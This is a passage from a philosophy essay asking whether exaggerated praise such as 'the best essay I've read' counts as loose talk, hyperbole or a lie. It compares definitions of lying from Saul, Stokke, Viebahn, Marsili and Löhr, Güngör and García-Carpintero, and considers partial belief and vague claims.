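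The mechanism can also make "best" convey "among the best". Hoek explains "Rob is six foot one" by combining the question of Rob's height to the nearest inch with a pretence that his height is a whole number of inches. Suppose the friend has read four hundred essays, including this one, and the writer wants to know which tenth of them his belongs to. The friend can speak as if the only possible places were first, forty-first, eighty-first and so on. Given that pretence, an essay is first if and only if it is in the top tenth, so "best" conveys that his is among the top forty. If he only wants to know which quarter it belongs to, the same reasoning puts it among the top hundred.

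If the writer asks "Is this the best essay you've read?", the literal ranking already answers him, so nothing needs to be subtracted. Güngör (2024) uses Hoek's mechanism to define lying in *Non-literal lies are not exculpatory*, and points out that the mechanism returns the literal content unchanged in such cases.

Hoek's mechanism works most clearly for praise when the question has only a few possible answers. If the writer asks "How good is it?", he has to guess how finely his friend is grading. With heights, the wording gives a clue, since someone who says that Rob is 185.42 centimetres tall is measuring more finely than someone who says six foot one. "Best" gives no such clue because it is at the top of every scale of quality, however coarse. The writer also has to guess the pretence, which is harder than recognising a famous story. The model that Kao and colleagues tested on prices represents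 this uncertainty with probabilities, whereas Hoek's mechanism produces a single message once the question and the pretence are fixed.

Hoek also warns that listeners don't ignore everything that goes beyond the question. If someone asks whether Emma is over twenty-one and hears "She's twenty-seven", the speaker has still claimed that Emma is twenty-seven. So the writer can't conclude that his friend wasn't claiming the ranking just because he only asked about submitting. He also needs some reason to think she was speaking as if, such as knowing how much she has read.

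### Telling the readings apart

The writer can try to find out what his friend meant by asking a follow-up question or considering what she would convey by denying her sentence. Neither Lasersohn nor Hoek discusses "the best essay I've read", so the replies in the table are what their accounts suggest a frank speaker would say, not experimental results.

| Test | Ranking within a group | Loose talk | Hyperbole |
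|---|---|---|---|
| "Literally the best?" | "Yes, the best this term" | "Well, one of the best" | "No, but it's very good" |
| "Better than Orwell's?" | "I only meant students' essays" | "Not quite, but not far off" | She laughs |
| "Of all the essays you have read?" | "No, just this term's" | "Near enough" | "You know what I mean" |
| "This isn't the best essay I've read" | She read a better one this term | It isn't among the best | It isn't very good |

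The word "literally" is more useful in a question about praise than in the praise itself. If it worked like "exactly", then "This is literally the best essay I've read" would leave no room for exaggeration, and would be false if the essay were only the third best. But people also use "literally" to strengthen an exaggeration, as in "I literally died laughing", so a friend who adds it may be no closer to the truth.

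The question about Orwell is a good way to reveal an unstated comparison group, because the friend can answer by naming it. It is less useful for telling the other two readings apart. A friend who meant "among the best" has made a claim about everything she has read, so the question is fair, if pedantic, but she might laugh at it just as a friend who was exaggerating would.

Denying "This is the best essay I've read" separates the ranking reading from the loose and exaggerated ones. As a ranking, "This isn't the best essay I've read" is hardly a criticism, since it is true of every essay but one. Yet a writer who hears it in reply to "Should I submit this?" will probably be discouraged. Hoek's mechanism predicts this, because denying the sentence denies its message that he should submit. The prediction is the same whether "best" was loose or exaggerated, so the test doesn't distinguish those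 two readings. A listener may also hear the denial as deliberate understatement, which would be discouraging for a different reason.

The hardest cases lie between loose talk and hyperbole. If the friend would rank the essay third out of four hundred, "best" is loose talk. If she would rank it hundredth, "best" is an exaggeration, and she expects the writer to notice the gap. At twentieth, it could be either. Lasersohn accepts that there may be no clear boundary between differences people can and can't ignore, but he thinks a speaker either ignores a particular difference or doesn't. If Sperber and Wilson are right that loose talk and hyperbole lie on a continuum, we should expect some undecided cases.

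Small liberties can also add up. Lasersohn imagines a conversation in which any time within fifteen minutes of three o'clock is close enough, and so is anywhere on Mary's block when the subject is her home. If she reaches her block at 3:14 but doesn't enter her house until much later, his rules still accept "Mary arrives home at 3:00." He leans towards accepting this but isn't sure it's right. A friend might call an essay "the best essay I've read" when she only skimmed it, would rank it third, and was thinking only of essays she read recently. Each of these liberties is minor, but it is just as unclear whether her praise is still close enough to the truth.

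Another weakness of all the follow-up questions is that the friend answers them after she has spoken. She may have had no particular group in mind when she said "best". If the writer then mentions Orwell, she can easily reply "I meant students' essays", and may even believe she meant that all along. Her answer is good evidence of the claim she is now willing to defend, but weaker evidence of the claim she was making.

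## Whether a lie can be told in non-literal words

Suppose the writer realizes that his friend was exaggerating and meant only that his essay is very good. Whether she lied to him depends on whether she believes even that, and on whether a speaker can lie by conveying a claim without stating it. Philosophers disagree about the second point.

An example helps to compare definitions of lying. Two friends, Maya and Ruth, have each read hundreds of essays, and both tell a writer, "This is the best essay I've read." Neither ranks it first or expects him to believe that she does. Maya thinks the essay is very good, while Ruth thinks it is poor but wants him to believe it is very good.

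In *The Lying-Misleading Distinction*, Viebahn (2021) starts from the usual view that a liar asserts something she believes to be false. Theorists disagree about what it takes to assert something.

Some theorists add that a liar must intend to deceive. This doesn't change the verdict on either friend, since Ruth intends to deceive the writer and Maya doesn't. Others add that the claim must be false. On that view, Ruth wouldn't have lied if she were a poor judge and the essay went on to win a prize, because she would have told the writer the truth by accident.

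Viebahn reviews several studies of such accidents. In 1981, Coleman and Kay described Katerina, who says she is sick to get out of an arithmetic test and turns out to have measles. A large majority of participants judged that she lied. Turri and Turri seemed to overturn this in 2015, when 90% of their participants chose the answer that a similar speaker "only thinks he lied". But when Wiegmann and colleagues reworded the answers to make clear that the statement had turned out to be true, a clear majority again said he had lied. So the prize would probably not excuse Ruth in most people's view.

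### Lying only in literal words

Jennifer Saul's definition, which Güngör quotes, begins with an exclusion. It applies only to speakers who aren't making a linguistic mistake or using metaphor, hyperbole or irony. Such a speaker lies if and only if she meets three conditions, where *p* stands for any claim:

1. She says that *p*.
2. She believes that *p* is false.
3. She takes herself to be in a warranting context, which is roughly a situation where speakers guarantee the truth of what they say.

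Güngör explains the exclusion with a real case that Saul discusses. At a bankruptcy hearing for Samuel Bronston's company, a lawyer asked him whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a large personal account in Switzerland, and he was charged with perjury. The US Supreme Court decided that a merely misleading statement isn't perjury.

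Saul agrees that Bronston only misled the lawyer, because he implied that he had never had a personal account but didn't say so. If she counted everything a speaker implies as said, Bronston would be a liar. But on Grice's account, people who exaggerate also only imply the milder claim. Saul therefore can't count "very good" as part of what Ruth says without also counting the false claim as part of what Bronston says, and she leaves figures of speech out of her definition of lying.

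Saul's definition of lying doesn't cover Maya, who is using hyperbole. Whether it covers Ruth depends on what hyperbole is. Ruth isn't using hyperbole by Nouwen's definition, because she thinks the essay is below the norm. By Saul's definition, she would then be lying when she said that the essay was the best she had read. This is a strange reason to call her a liar, because she never wanted the writer to believe it.

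Andreas Stokke's definition of lying has no explicit exclusion for non-literal speech. For Stokke, a speaker lies if and only if she says that *p*, proposes to make *p* common ground and believes that *p* is false. *Common ground* is the information that people in a conversation treat as shared. A guest who announces that the last train leaves at midnight proposes that everyone take this for granted from then on.

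Stokke allows what a speaker says to depend partly on the question she is answering. In his example, Doris insulted her boss, Sean, at an office party, but he took it lightly and they stayed friends. She later lost her job in cutbacks. Her ex-husband, William, doesn't want Elizabeth to hire her, and tells Elizabeth, "She insulted Sean at a party." If Elizabeth has asked why Doris lost her job, William is lying. If she has asked how Doris gets on with Sean, he is only misleading her. But Stokke also ties what a speaker says closely to the meanings of her words. So on his account, a speaker who calls something "the best I've read" doesn't say that it is very good, whatever question she is answering.

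The philosopher Jessica Keiser objected that Stokke's definition would make everyone who speaks figuratively a liar. Maya, for instance, would be lying when she says the essay is the best she has read, because she believes this is false. According to Güngör, Stokke replies that figurative speakers don't propose to make the literal content common ground. Maya isn't asking the writer to accept her ranking, so she isn't lying.

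The same reply implies that Ruth hasn't lied on Stokke's definition, which requires a liar to say something and also propose that the listener accept it. Ruth says that the essay is the best she has read but proposes only that the writer accept that it is very good. She doesn't fit Stokke's description of misleading either, because he describes a speaker who believes what she says but not what she implies, and Ruth believes neither claim.

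### The party with no food

Viebahn thinks people can lie in figurative language. In one of his two main examples, Carl is at a party and desperately wants Daisy to come. When he calls her, she says she will come only if there is some food. Carl knows the guests have eaten it all, but he tells her, "There's tons of food left."

The other is the gardener, Ada, who says she has tomatoes coming out of her ears. In the full story, her crop was exceptionally bad and she wants Bill to think it was great.

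Viebahn thinks that Carl and Ada are lying, although neither has literally said the false thing that the listener is supposed to believe.

He supports this with a test that Stokke also uses. The test is whether a speaker accused of lying can deny it without contradicting what she did earlier. The doctor could do this only after her longer answer.

The test also works for praise. Viebahn describes Amy, who meets a painter at his exhibition opening. She admires his technique but doesn't like the paintings overall. If he asks whether she likes them and she answers "Yes, I like them", she can't consistently deny that she lied. If she instead answers "The composition is great and the brushwork is excellent", she can point out that she never claimed to like the paintings and that she meant what she said about the technique. That defense wouldn't work against an accusation of trying to deceive him,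 so the test has to use an accusation of lying.

Ada has no such defence, because she can't consistently reply that she never claimed to have had a great crop and only claimed to have tomatoes coming out of her ears. Similarly, if the writer finds out what Ruth really thinks, she can hardly tell him, "I never claimed that your essay was very good. I only claimed that it was the best I'd read." Ruth and Maya can both consistently deny that they were ranking his essay above Orwell's. Maya doesn't need to deny anything else, because she believes that the essay is very good.

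A true ranking would let Ruth mislead without lying. In *Lying, Misleading and Fairness*, Viebahn discusses an example by the philosopher Sam Berstler. Judith finds her brother Quentin's cake disgusting and can't bring herself to call it delicious, so she says, "This is the best dessert I've had all week." The only other dessert she has had is a badly burned baking experiment. She has told the truth, and she can consistently deny having claimed that the cake was delicious. The teacher marking coursework could likewise call a poor essay the best she has read this term and, if that were true, only mislead the student. Ruth uses the same words to produce the same false belief, but on Viebahn's account she lies, because she doesn't mean a ranking and so can't consistently say that she only claimed one.

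Saul suggests instead that people call Ada's remark a lie only when they are thinking of lying as deceptiveness in general. Viebahn answers that this explanation doesn't fit the results of the denial test, because Ada and Amy are both deceptive but only Amy can consistently deny that she lied.

Viebahn admits that the test is less clear for irony. In his example, Greta has studied hard for an exam but thinks it would be uncool to admit it. When Henry asks, she rolls her eyes and says, "Of course I have studied for the exam." If the irony is obvious, he thinks that she can't consistently deny lying. If it isn't, she may be able to insist that she meant her words literally, and they are literally true.

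### What the speaker has to defend

Viebahn concludes that it doesn't matter whether a speaker puts the false claim into words. What matters is whether she commits herself to it. On his definition, a speaker lies if and only if there is a claim *p* such that:

1. She performs a communicative act that has *p* as part of its content.
2. She intends to communicate *p*.
3. She commits herself to *p*.
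4. She believes that *p* is false.

By commitment he means a responsibility to defend the claim that one knows *p*. Like Marsili, he tests for this responsibility with challenges. If a speaker asserts that the capital of Paraguay is Asunción and is asked "Do you really know that?", she can't consistently reply that she never claimed to. She could if she had added "I think", though she would still have to answer a listener who asked why she thinks so.

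Viebahn compares people who mislead with people who add "I think". The doctor who says that she saw the son yesterday can dismiss the question "How do you know he is fine today?", but she can't as easily dismiss "What makes you think he is fine today?", because she suggested that he was.

Viebahn suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a speaker can sometimes avoid commitment to an additive implicature, such as the doctor's suggestion that the son is still fine, but not to a substitutional one. Amy's suggestion that she likes the paintings is additive, but Ruth's "very good" replaces her ranking, so Ruth is lying by his definition. Maya also commits herself to the essay's being very good, but she isn't lying because she believes it.

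Viebahn's test for commitment doesn't always work for praise, as he concedes when he discusses the cake. If Judith had said "It's delicious", it would have been strange for Quentin to ask how she knew, since he had just watched her eat it. Viebahn replies that she is still committed, and that the question is strange only because her evidence is obvious. It would be just as strange to ask someone in pain how she knows that she is in pain. The question may also be strange when the friend praises an essay, if she means that she loved it. In such cases Viebahn has to rely on the intuition that the speaker is committed, because a challenge can't confirm it.

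A speaker may also weaken her commitment to what she says. In an example from the philosopher Don Fallis, a witness gives a suspect a false alibi but adds that he himself is really bad with dates and times. Fallis thinks the witness is clearly lying even though he takes no responsibility for the claim. Viebahn answers that the witness takes some responsibility, and that whether he lies depends on how much the remark weakens his claim. Ruth might say, "I'm no judge of essays, but this is the best I've read." She is still lying if the writer should take this as ordinary modesty, but not if it reduces her praise to a guess. Viebahn accepts that the boundary between lying and misleading is vague.

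Manuel García-Carpintero and Jessica Pepp object that people who merely mislead are also committed to what they suggest. Pepp thinks that the doctor who saw the son yesterday can't consistently dismiss the question "How do you know nothing terrible happened to him today?" To test this, Viebahn imagines a sincere doctor who gives the same answer but hasn't heard about the son's death. She could naturally reply that she doesn't know, and that this is why she didn't claim that he was fine today. Viebahn argues that if her reply is consistent, so is the insincere doctor's, because they said the same thing. The argument is persuasive about the doctor, but it depends on a judgement about what sounds consistent, and Viebahn says that this needs empirical study.

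### Objections to defining lies by commitment

Marsili and Löhr, in *Saying, commitment, and the lying–misleading distinction*, argue that Viebahn's definition is circular. Under it, a speaker is committed if she can't consistently dismiss a challenge. Viebahn explains that a dismissal is inconsistent if she denies a responsibility she took on or a speech act she performed. Applying the test therefore requires already knowing whether she took on the responsibility or made the assertion. If Ruth protests that she was only being enthusiastic and never claimed the essay was good, her protest is consistent only if she never claimed it, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

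The circularity is a bigger problem for defining lying than for judging whether Ruth lied. Most people would find her protest absurd without consulting any theory, so the test can still be evidence that she lied. But the test doesn't explain why she is committed, and Marsili and Löhr think Viebahn would need a separate account of commitment to explain that.

Marsili and Löhr also think that Viebahn's definition covers too much, because speakers are committed to whatever follows from their claims. Suppose Ruth tells a writer, "Your essay is very good," and later adds, "If it's very good, you should submit it." She believes the second sentence but not the first. Together they commit her to the claim that he should submit the essay, which she thinks is false and may want him to believe. On Viebahn's definition, she lies again when she says the second sentence. Marsili and Löhr, who use an abstract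 example, think this is plainly wrong, because a speaker who says only something she believes isn't telling a new lie.

Viebahn could try to exclude claims that merely follow from what a speaker says, but Marsili and Löhr warn that such a rule may also exclude what a speaker takes for granted, because the two are closely related. This would be a problem for Viebahn, who thinks that people can lie by taking a falsehood for granted. In his example, Harry wants Rosa to believe that John is rich and asks her, "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?", although John has no car. Ruth could do the same by asking, "How did you manage to write such a brilliant essay?"

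Their remaining objection is that the definition covers too little, because speakers rarely have to show that they *know* what they assert. In their example, Amadeus says that snakes are ovoviviparous and Barbie agrees, so it would be odd for her to demand proof that he knows it. If commitment meant a duty to provide this proof, people would seldom be committed to anything and would seldom lie. Similarly, a vain writer who already agrees that his essay is superb has no reason to challenge Ruth's praise, but his agreement doesn't make her any more honest. Viebahn could avoid the objection by dropping the knowledge requirement and requiring only that speakers be responsible for the truth of their claims.

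Marsili and Löhr propose a simpler definition that still requires liars to say something but widens what counts as saying. Following Grice, they hold that a figurative speaker only makes as if to say the literal thing. Nobody could sensibly think that Ada means her words literally, so her listener replaces the literal claim with "I've had a great crop". Marsili and Löhr use *inflated saying* for what a speaker says or, if she only makes as if to say something, for the claim that replaces it. A speaker lies if she says something in this inflated sense, asserts it and doesn't believe it. They let readers choose their own account of what else asserting requires.

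By this definition, Ruth lies about the essay being very good, while Maya sincerely asserts that it is. Bronston and the doctor still only mislead, because they mean what they literally say and imply something more. Marsili and Löhr add an optional clause for claims that a speaker takes for granted, such as Harry's claim about the Mercedes.

Suppose a friend has only skimmed the essay and has no opinion about whether it is good, but calls it the best she has read. Marsili and Löhr's definition also counts this as a lie, because she doesn't believe her claim. Stokke and Viebahn's doesn't, because it requires a liar to believe that her claim is false. Marsili and Löhr's verdict seems right if she expects the writer to rely on her judgement, because she hasn't formed one. However, they mention that the condition about belief may need revision.

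### Lies that are literally true

Güngör has a further objection to definitions that simply add substitutional implicatures to what a speaker says. He imagines a game show contestant who has to find the city of Crotone, which is in the arch of the Italian boot, on a map of Italy. The contestant phones Zeynep, who knows where Crotone is but resents him for not helping her in the past. If she tells him that it is in the heel, she lies, and she can't excuse herself by saying that he knew the city wasn't in a real heel.

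But she could also say, "Crotone is not in the arch of the Italian boot." This is literally true, since no city is inside a boot, and she believes it. She is still lying. On the usual view, listeners look for a substitutional implicature when a speaker openly says something false. Zeynep hasn't said anything false, so they would have no reason to look for one, and the definition would not cover her lie.

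It isn't clear that this defeats Marsili and Löhr. They find a gap wherever nobody could sensibly think that the speaker means her words literally, and nobody needs to check whether a city is inside a shoe. Güngör's example of loose talk is harder for them. Ali wants everybody to arrive at his party at roughly six. Zeynep knows that Salim arrived at 6:01, but she wants Ali to shout at him, so she says, "He did not arrive at 6." This is literally true, and she doesn't seem to be replacing one meaning with another as Ada does. But Güngör thinks that she is lying, because Ali cares only about the approximate time.

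His solution is to build Hoek's mechanism into the definition of lying. In that mechanism, which explained the remark about Sherlock Holmes's hat, a literal claim *p*, a background pretence *q* and a question under discussion *Q* together determine the message. Güngör writes the message as Q(p ↾ q). A speaker lies if and only if:

1. She says that *p*.
2. She proposes to make Q(p ↾ q) common ground.
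3. She believes that Q(p ↾ q) is false.

This resembles Stokke's definition, except that the speaker no longer has to propose and disbelieve the literal claim itself. The definition handles Zeynep's lies because of a property that Hoek proved:

Q(¬p ↾ q) = ¬Q(p ↾ q)

Denying a sentence swaps the situations where it is true with those where it is false. If the pretence and the question stay the same, denial reverses the message in the same way. "Crotone is in the arch" conveys where Crotone really is, so "Crotone is not in the arch" conveys that it is somewhere else, which Zeynep knows is false. Similarly, "He arrived at 6" conveys that Salim arrived at roughly six, so denying it conveys that he didn't arrive around then.

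Suppose the writer asks Maya and Ruth whether he should submit his essay, and both answer that it is the best they have read. Both convey that he should submit it, but only Maya believes this, so only Ruth lies. Whether the answer is a lie may depend on the question. If he asks only whether Ruth enjoyed the essay, and she thinks it is poor but enjoyed its jokes, she isn't lying when she gives the same answer.

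Friends often praise an essay before anyone has asked a question. Güngör says that every conversation has at least one question in the background, the question of how things are. But this question is too general to turn a figurative sentence into a true message, because it gives listeners no reason to drop any part of the literal meaning. Maya tells the truth only if there is a narrower question, such as whether the essay is any good. A writer who has just handed over his essay has probably raised that question without asking it. If she praises an old essay of his out of the blue, it is less obvious which question she is answering.

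His definition also allows for people misleading others while speaking figuratively. In his example, Ali loves Fatma but has forgotten to buy her a birthday present. When she asks whether he bought one, he replies, "You are the cream in my coffee." He sincerely asserts that he loves her but misleadingly implies that he has a present for her. A friend could do something similar if she loved the first half of the writer's essay, stopped there, and was asked whether she had finished it. "It's the best essay I've read!" would truthfully convey her opinion but falsely suggest that she had read to the end.

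Güngör complains that Viebahn doesn't explain how listeners work out which claim a figurative speaker is committed to. Güngör's own definition explains more, but it relies on context to supply the question and the pretence, and with praise it can be unclear whether a pretence is in place. A jealous friend might think an essay is superb but want to discourage its writer. When he asks whether to submit it, she says, "It's not the best essay I've read." If the pretence is in place, she has conveyed that he shouldn't submit it, and she is lying. But she can reply that she only said it wasn't the best, which was true. Zeynep couldn't give a similar reply about the boot. The friend's reply is mean but seems consistent, which suggests that she misled him without lying. Güngör can agree by saying that no pretence was in place, but his definition doesn't explain how to tell whether one was.

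### Denying that figures of speech can be lies

García-Carpintero accepts that speakers can assert things they don't say, but he thinks lying requires both asserting and saying. On his definition, which Viebahn quotes, a speaker lies in communicating *p* if and only if she commits herself to *p* as asserters do, her utterance makes *p* explicit, and she believes *p* is false. He counts some things as explicit that Stokke doesn't, including claims a speaker takes for granted, such as Harry's. He doesn't count conversational implicatures as explicit, so he denies that people can lie figuratively.

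He can still call Ada a liar. He points out that the metaphor about tomatoes coming out of one's ears is "pretty dead", so people may use it as an ordinary expression for having plenty. In that case Ada has lied literally by saying that she had a great crop. "Tons of food" may be dead in the same way. Viebahn replies with fresher examples. He thinks that Ada would be lying just as much if she said that the tomato god had been watching her crop, and so would Carl if he said that there was enough food to feed the entire town.

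Some exaggerations used in praise are worn out. "Incredible" once described things that people couldn't believe, but a friend who calls an essay incredible now just means that it is extremely good. "The best essay I've read" seems less worn, since people still use it for real rankings. So on García-Carpintero's definition, Ruth would lie by calling the essay incredible but not by calling it the best she has read, although she would be trying to deceive the writer about the same thing in both cases. García-Carpintero could accept this, because any theory that separates lying from misleading has to make lying depend partly on the choice of words. But the contrast seems less natural here than in the case of the doctor, whose longer answer contains a truth she can defend.

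Ordinary speakers' judgments don't clearly support either side. Viebahn reports a 2019 study by Weissman and Terkourafi, who wrote fifteen stories in which a speaker implied something she didn't believe. Participants judged that she had lied in only two of them. Wiegmann later repeated the study but stated explicitly that the speaker wanted the listener to believe the false claim. The average rating then fell clearly on the "lie" side of the scale in nine of the fifteen stories. In a 2021 study by Reins and Wiegmann, participants who thought a speaker had committed herself to something she disbelieved also tended to think she had lied. This fits Viebahn's theory, although participants may not have understood commitment as he does.

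These studies covered many kinds of implicature, so they are only indirect evidence about exaggeration. A more direct test would give participants the same story about a poor essay and have the friend say either "It's very good" or "It's the best I've read." García-Carpintero's view suggests participants should be less willing to call the exaggeration a lie. If Viebahn, Güngör or Marsili and Löhr are right, the ratings for the two remarks should be about the same.

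### What the dispute leaves open

The table gives the verdict of each definition if both friends mean that the essay is very good.

| Definition | Maya, who thinks it is very good | Ruth, who thinks it is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Saul | Not covered | Not covered, unless her remark isn't hyperbole |
| Stokke | Doesn't lie | Doesn't lie |
| Viebahn | Doesn't lie | Lies |
| Marsili and Löhr | Doesn't lie | Lies |
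| Güngör | Doesn't lie | Lies |
| García-Carpintero | Doesn't lie | Doesn't lie, unless "the best I've read" simply means "very good" |

None of these philosophers wants to call Maya a liar. Keiser's objection troubled Stokke because it would have made speakers like her liars. They can also agree that Ruth is trying to make the writer believe something she thinks is false, but they disagree about whether she has to put the false claim into words for it to count as a lie. Marsili and Löhr doubt that everyone will ever agree on this, because philosophers and ordinary speakers have conflicting intuitions about particular cases. They suggest that lying may be a matter of degree.

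Whether Ruth lies could still matter morally, since many philosophers think that lying is worse than misleading, other things being equal. Saul finds this preference "really rather puzzling", because liars and misleaders both try to create a false belief.

Berstler appeals to fairness to defend the preference for misleading over lying, as Viebahn explains. Words keep their meanings because speakers generally assert sentences only when they believe what those sentences mean, and because listeners generally trust them. Everybody benefits from these conventions, so a liar who breaks them treats the whole linguistic community unfairly. Someone who misleads by implying a falsehood doesn't break them.

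Viebahn objects that figurative liars don't break these conventions either. The conventions concern the ordinary meanings of sentences, and Carl doesn't assert that there are literally tons of food. Yet his lie seems just as wrong as "There's lots of food left" would have been. Similarly, Ruth uses "best" without meaning the ranking, but so does Maya, who has done nothing wrong. The unfairness that Berstler describes therefore can't explain what is wrong with Ruth's praise. Viebahn adds that a lie seems to wrong the person who hears it more than people who aren't involved.

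Viebahn and Felix Timmermann think that commitment can make a moral difference, but that misleading isn't always better than lying. When Amy praises the brushwork, the painter can notice that she hasn't said whether she likes the paintings, and he can ask again if he wants to know. This makes her evasive answer better than a lie if she isn't sure that he wants honesty. In their other example, John, a keen cook with little talent, gets upset when his wife, Joanne, isn't enthusiastic about his food, so she has concluded that he prefers insincere compliments. When he oversalts the soup, she could say, "It was the best fish soup I've ever tasted. It was delicious!" Or she could say that her mother used to cook that soup on Christmas Eve and that she loved it. They think the evasive answer is worse here, because it may make John suspicious and reveal an opinion that he doesn't want to hear.

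If the writer wants to know whether to submit his essay, he is more like the painter than like John. If Ruth sincerely tells him only that his introduction is elegant, he may notice that she hasn't mentioned the argument and ask about it. He has no such clue if she calls the essay the best he could hope to see her read, or simply the best she has read. Exaggerating is then worse than evading, though it may be kinder at the time.

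García-Carpintero, who thinks that people can assert things without saying them, could agree that Ruth committed herself to the claim that the essay is very good, and deny only that she lied. If commitment makes the moral difference, she wronged the writer in the same way whether or not she lied.

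## Praise that is still too high after the discount

Maya and Ruth are easy to tell apart because Maya thinks the essay is very good and Ruth thinks it is poor. Many friends have an opinion somewhere in between, which makes it harder to say where exaggeration ends and lying begins. Suppose a friend rates essays from 0 to 10, where 5 is an ordinary essay and 10 is the best the friend has read. Suppose also that when the writer or one of his friends says "This is the best essay I've read," the others normally take it to mean "about 8, and I enjoyed it."

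### Four opinions behind one sentence

Four friends who all enjoyed the essay say this to the writer. Maya would give it 8, Clara 6 and Ruth 3. Helen would also give it 8, but she wants the writer to take her literally so that he will enter a competition. The verdicts in the table hold only if people can lie in figurative language, which Viebahn accepts and García-Carpintero denies.

| Friend | Her opinion | What she wants him to believe | Verdict |
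|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 8 | About 8 | Neither a lie nor misleading |
| Clara | 6 | About 8 | Borderline |
| Ruth | 3 | About 8 | A lie |
| Helen | 8 | 10 | Usually a lie, occasionally only misleading |

All four friends say "10", so you can't tell from their words which ones are honest. A friend's honesty depends on how far her opinion falls short of the number she wants the writer to settle on. Maya expects him to come down to 8, whereas Helen hopes he will stay at 10.

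Habitual exaggeration also conveys enjoyment, which a friend can lie about even when she is truthful about quality. She might give the essay 8, for example, but have found it a chore to read. The lie hardly matters if the writer only wants to know whether to submit the essay, but it matters a good deal if he wrote it to make her laugh.

### Lying about a vague claim

Ruth might argue that nobody can lie with a claim as vague as "about 8". A liar has to disbelieve some particular claim, and the friends have never settled whether a 7 or a 6 counts as "about 8".

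That argument would excuse too much. In *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, Marsili (2014) describes Mickey, who wants Daisy to go out with Donald and tells her, "Donald is not bald." Mickey thinks Donald is nearly bald. Baldness has no exact cutoff, and Mickey doesn't consider his sentence completely false, but he still seems to be lying.

Marsili analyses the example with fuzzy logic, which gives sentences degrees of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Mickey considers his sentence 0.3 true. If any value below 1 made a sentence a lie, people would be lying when they said things they considered 0.99 true. A limit of 0.5 looks more sensible, but Marsili sees no reason to treat 0.5 as a lie and 0.51 as honest, and he doubts that people notice such small differences in their own beliefs. Since lying is a conscious choice, he suggests that a lie must seem noticeably closer to false than to true to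 the speaker.

The same method works for the essay. Suppose, for illustration, that "about 8" has a truth value of 1 for an 8, and that this value falls by 0.25 with each point below that. The value is then 0 for Ruth's 3 and 0.5 for Clara's 6. If it falls by only 0.2 per point, Clara's value is 0.6, and if it falls by a third, her value is 0.33. Ruth's value is 0 at all three rates, so her defence fails whichever one we use. The verdict on Clara depends on the rate, which nobody could specify.

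Clara could say that 6 may well count as "about 8". But she probably knows roughly how good an essay the writer will imagine when he hears her praise. If she expects him to imagine one worth at least 7, and is sure that his is worth 6, she wants him to believe something she thinks is false. If she expects him to understand only that his essay is better than ordinary, she believes what she wants him to believe. If she never thought about it that precisely, there may be no right answer to whether she lied. Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* allows for a gradual transition between sincerity and insincerity.

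### Half believing the praise

Clara is certain that the essay is a 6. Another friend might arrive at 6 while unsure how good it is. Suppose the whole argument depends on a surprising claim about a date. This friend would give the essay an 8 if the claim is right and a 3 if it is wrong. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it is right, so her expected score is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. She then tells the writer that it is the best essay she has read.

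This friend doesn't know whether "about 8" is true, whereas Mickey knows the state of Donald's hair and says something partly true about it. Definitions that require a liar to believe her claim is false don't specify how confident she must be. The philosopher Thomas Carson suggested she must think it at least probably false, but Marsili finds this too strict. In his example, Erwin asks whether his cat is dead, and Niels says no, although he thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it is dead. That chance may be too low to count as "probably", yet Niels seems to be lying.

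Carson also offered a weaker condition, that the speaker doesn't believe her claim. Marsili thinks this covers too much. A politician who doesn't know what "LGBT" stands for might assure a journalist that LGBT rights are central to his party. He has no idea whether this is true, and Marsili says he is bluffing rather than lying. The friend who praises an essay she has only skimmed is in a similar position, so by this reasoning she isn't lying either. However, the definition Marsili proposes with Löhr counts her praise as a lie.

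Marsili settles on a condition between Carson's two, under which a speaker lies if she asserts something she thinks is more likely false than true. So the friend who gives the date a 0.6 chance of being right doesn't lie. If she gave it 0.4, her average would drop only from 6 to 5, but she would be lying.

The first friend is still at fault for hiding a 0.4 chance that the essay is poor, which the writer would want to know about before he submitted it. But hiding a doubt is a different fault from lying. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili discusses a political leader who flatly states that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction when he thinks only that it probably does. Marsili calls the statement inaccurate, and perhaps misleading, but not a lie. The friend could have disclosed the doubt by saying, "If you're right about the date, it's the best essay I've read."

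Marsili also holds that sincerity comes in degrees, though lying doesn't, and concludes in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs* that a lie is more blameworthy the less sincere it is. So if Clara lies, her lie is less serious than Ruth's. It may still do more harm, because a writer may rely on Clara and ignore Ruth. *Lying, more or less* (Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, 2020) uses computer simulations to study how the damage to a listener's beliefs depends on both the severity of such partial lies and the listener's trust in the liar.

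The direction of the error may matter too. Marsili imagines that the political leader is 0.75 confident and says either "certainly" or "perhaps", which Marsili treats as expressing confidence of 1 and 0.5. Both words are 0.25 away from the leader's actual confidence, but "certainly" seems more insincere. Marsili thinks this is because "certainly" strengthens the speaker's commitment to the claim and "perhaps" weakens it.

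This explanation doesn't fit praise neatly. Calling an essay "the best" gives it a higher grade than "very good" does, but it doesn't commit a friend any more firmly to the claim that the essay is very good. Understatement can also be imprudent. If an essay deserves an 8 and a friend calls it passable, the writer may decide not to submit it.

Adding "might" doesn't help Ruth either. If Pablo is certain that it isn't raining in Madrid and says "Maybe it is raining in Madrid," Marsili thinks that he misleads without lying, because he has only offered a hypothesis. But when Ruth says "This might be the best essay I've read," she hedges only the ranking. Nobody would sincerely say that of an essay they thought might be mediocre, so the writer will still take her to mean that his essay is very good.

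### When the writer applies a different discount

A friend can also misjudge how far the writer will scale her praise down. Suppose Maya says "best" to a newcomer who doesn't know the group's habit, and he takes her to mean 10. She hasn't lied, because she believes the claim she meant him to understand, but she has unintentionally misled him. Saul, as Viebahn reports, points out that people can mislead without intending to but can't lie unintentionally. If the newcomer gave no sign of taking her literally, misleading him was bad luck, but if he had just told her how proud he was to have written the best essay somebody else had ever read, she was careless.

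Ruth has still lied if the writer makes the opposite mistake. If he has learned to distrust her and takes her praise to mean 3, he ends up with her real opinion. But as Saul also notes, lying to someone, unlike misleading him, doesn't require success.

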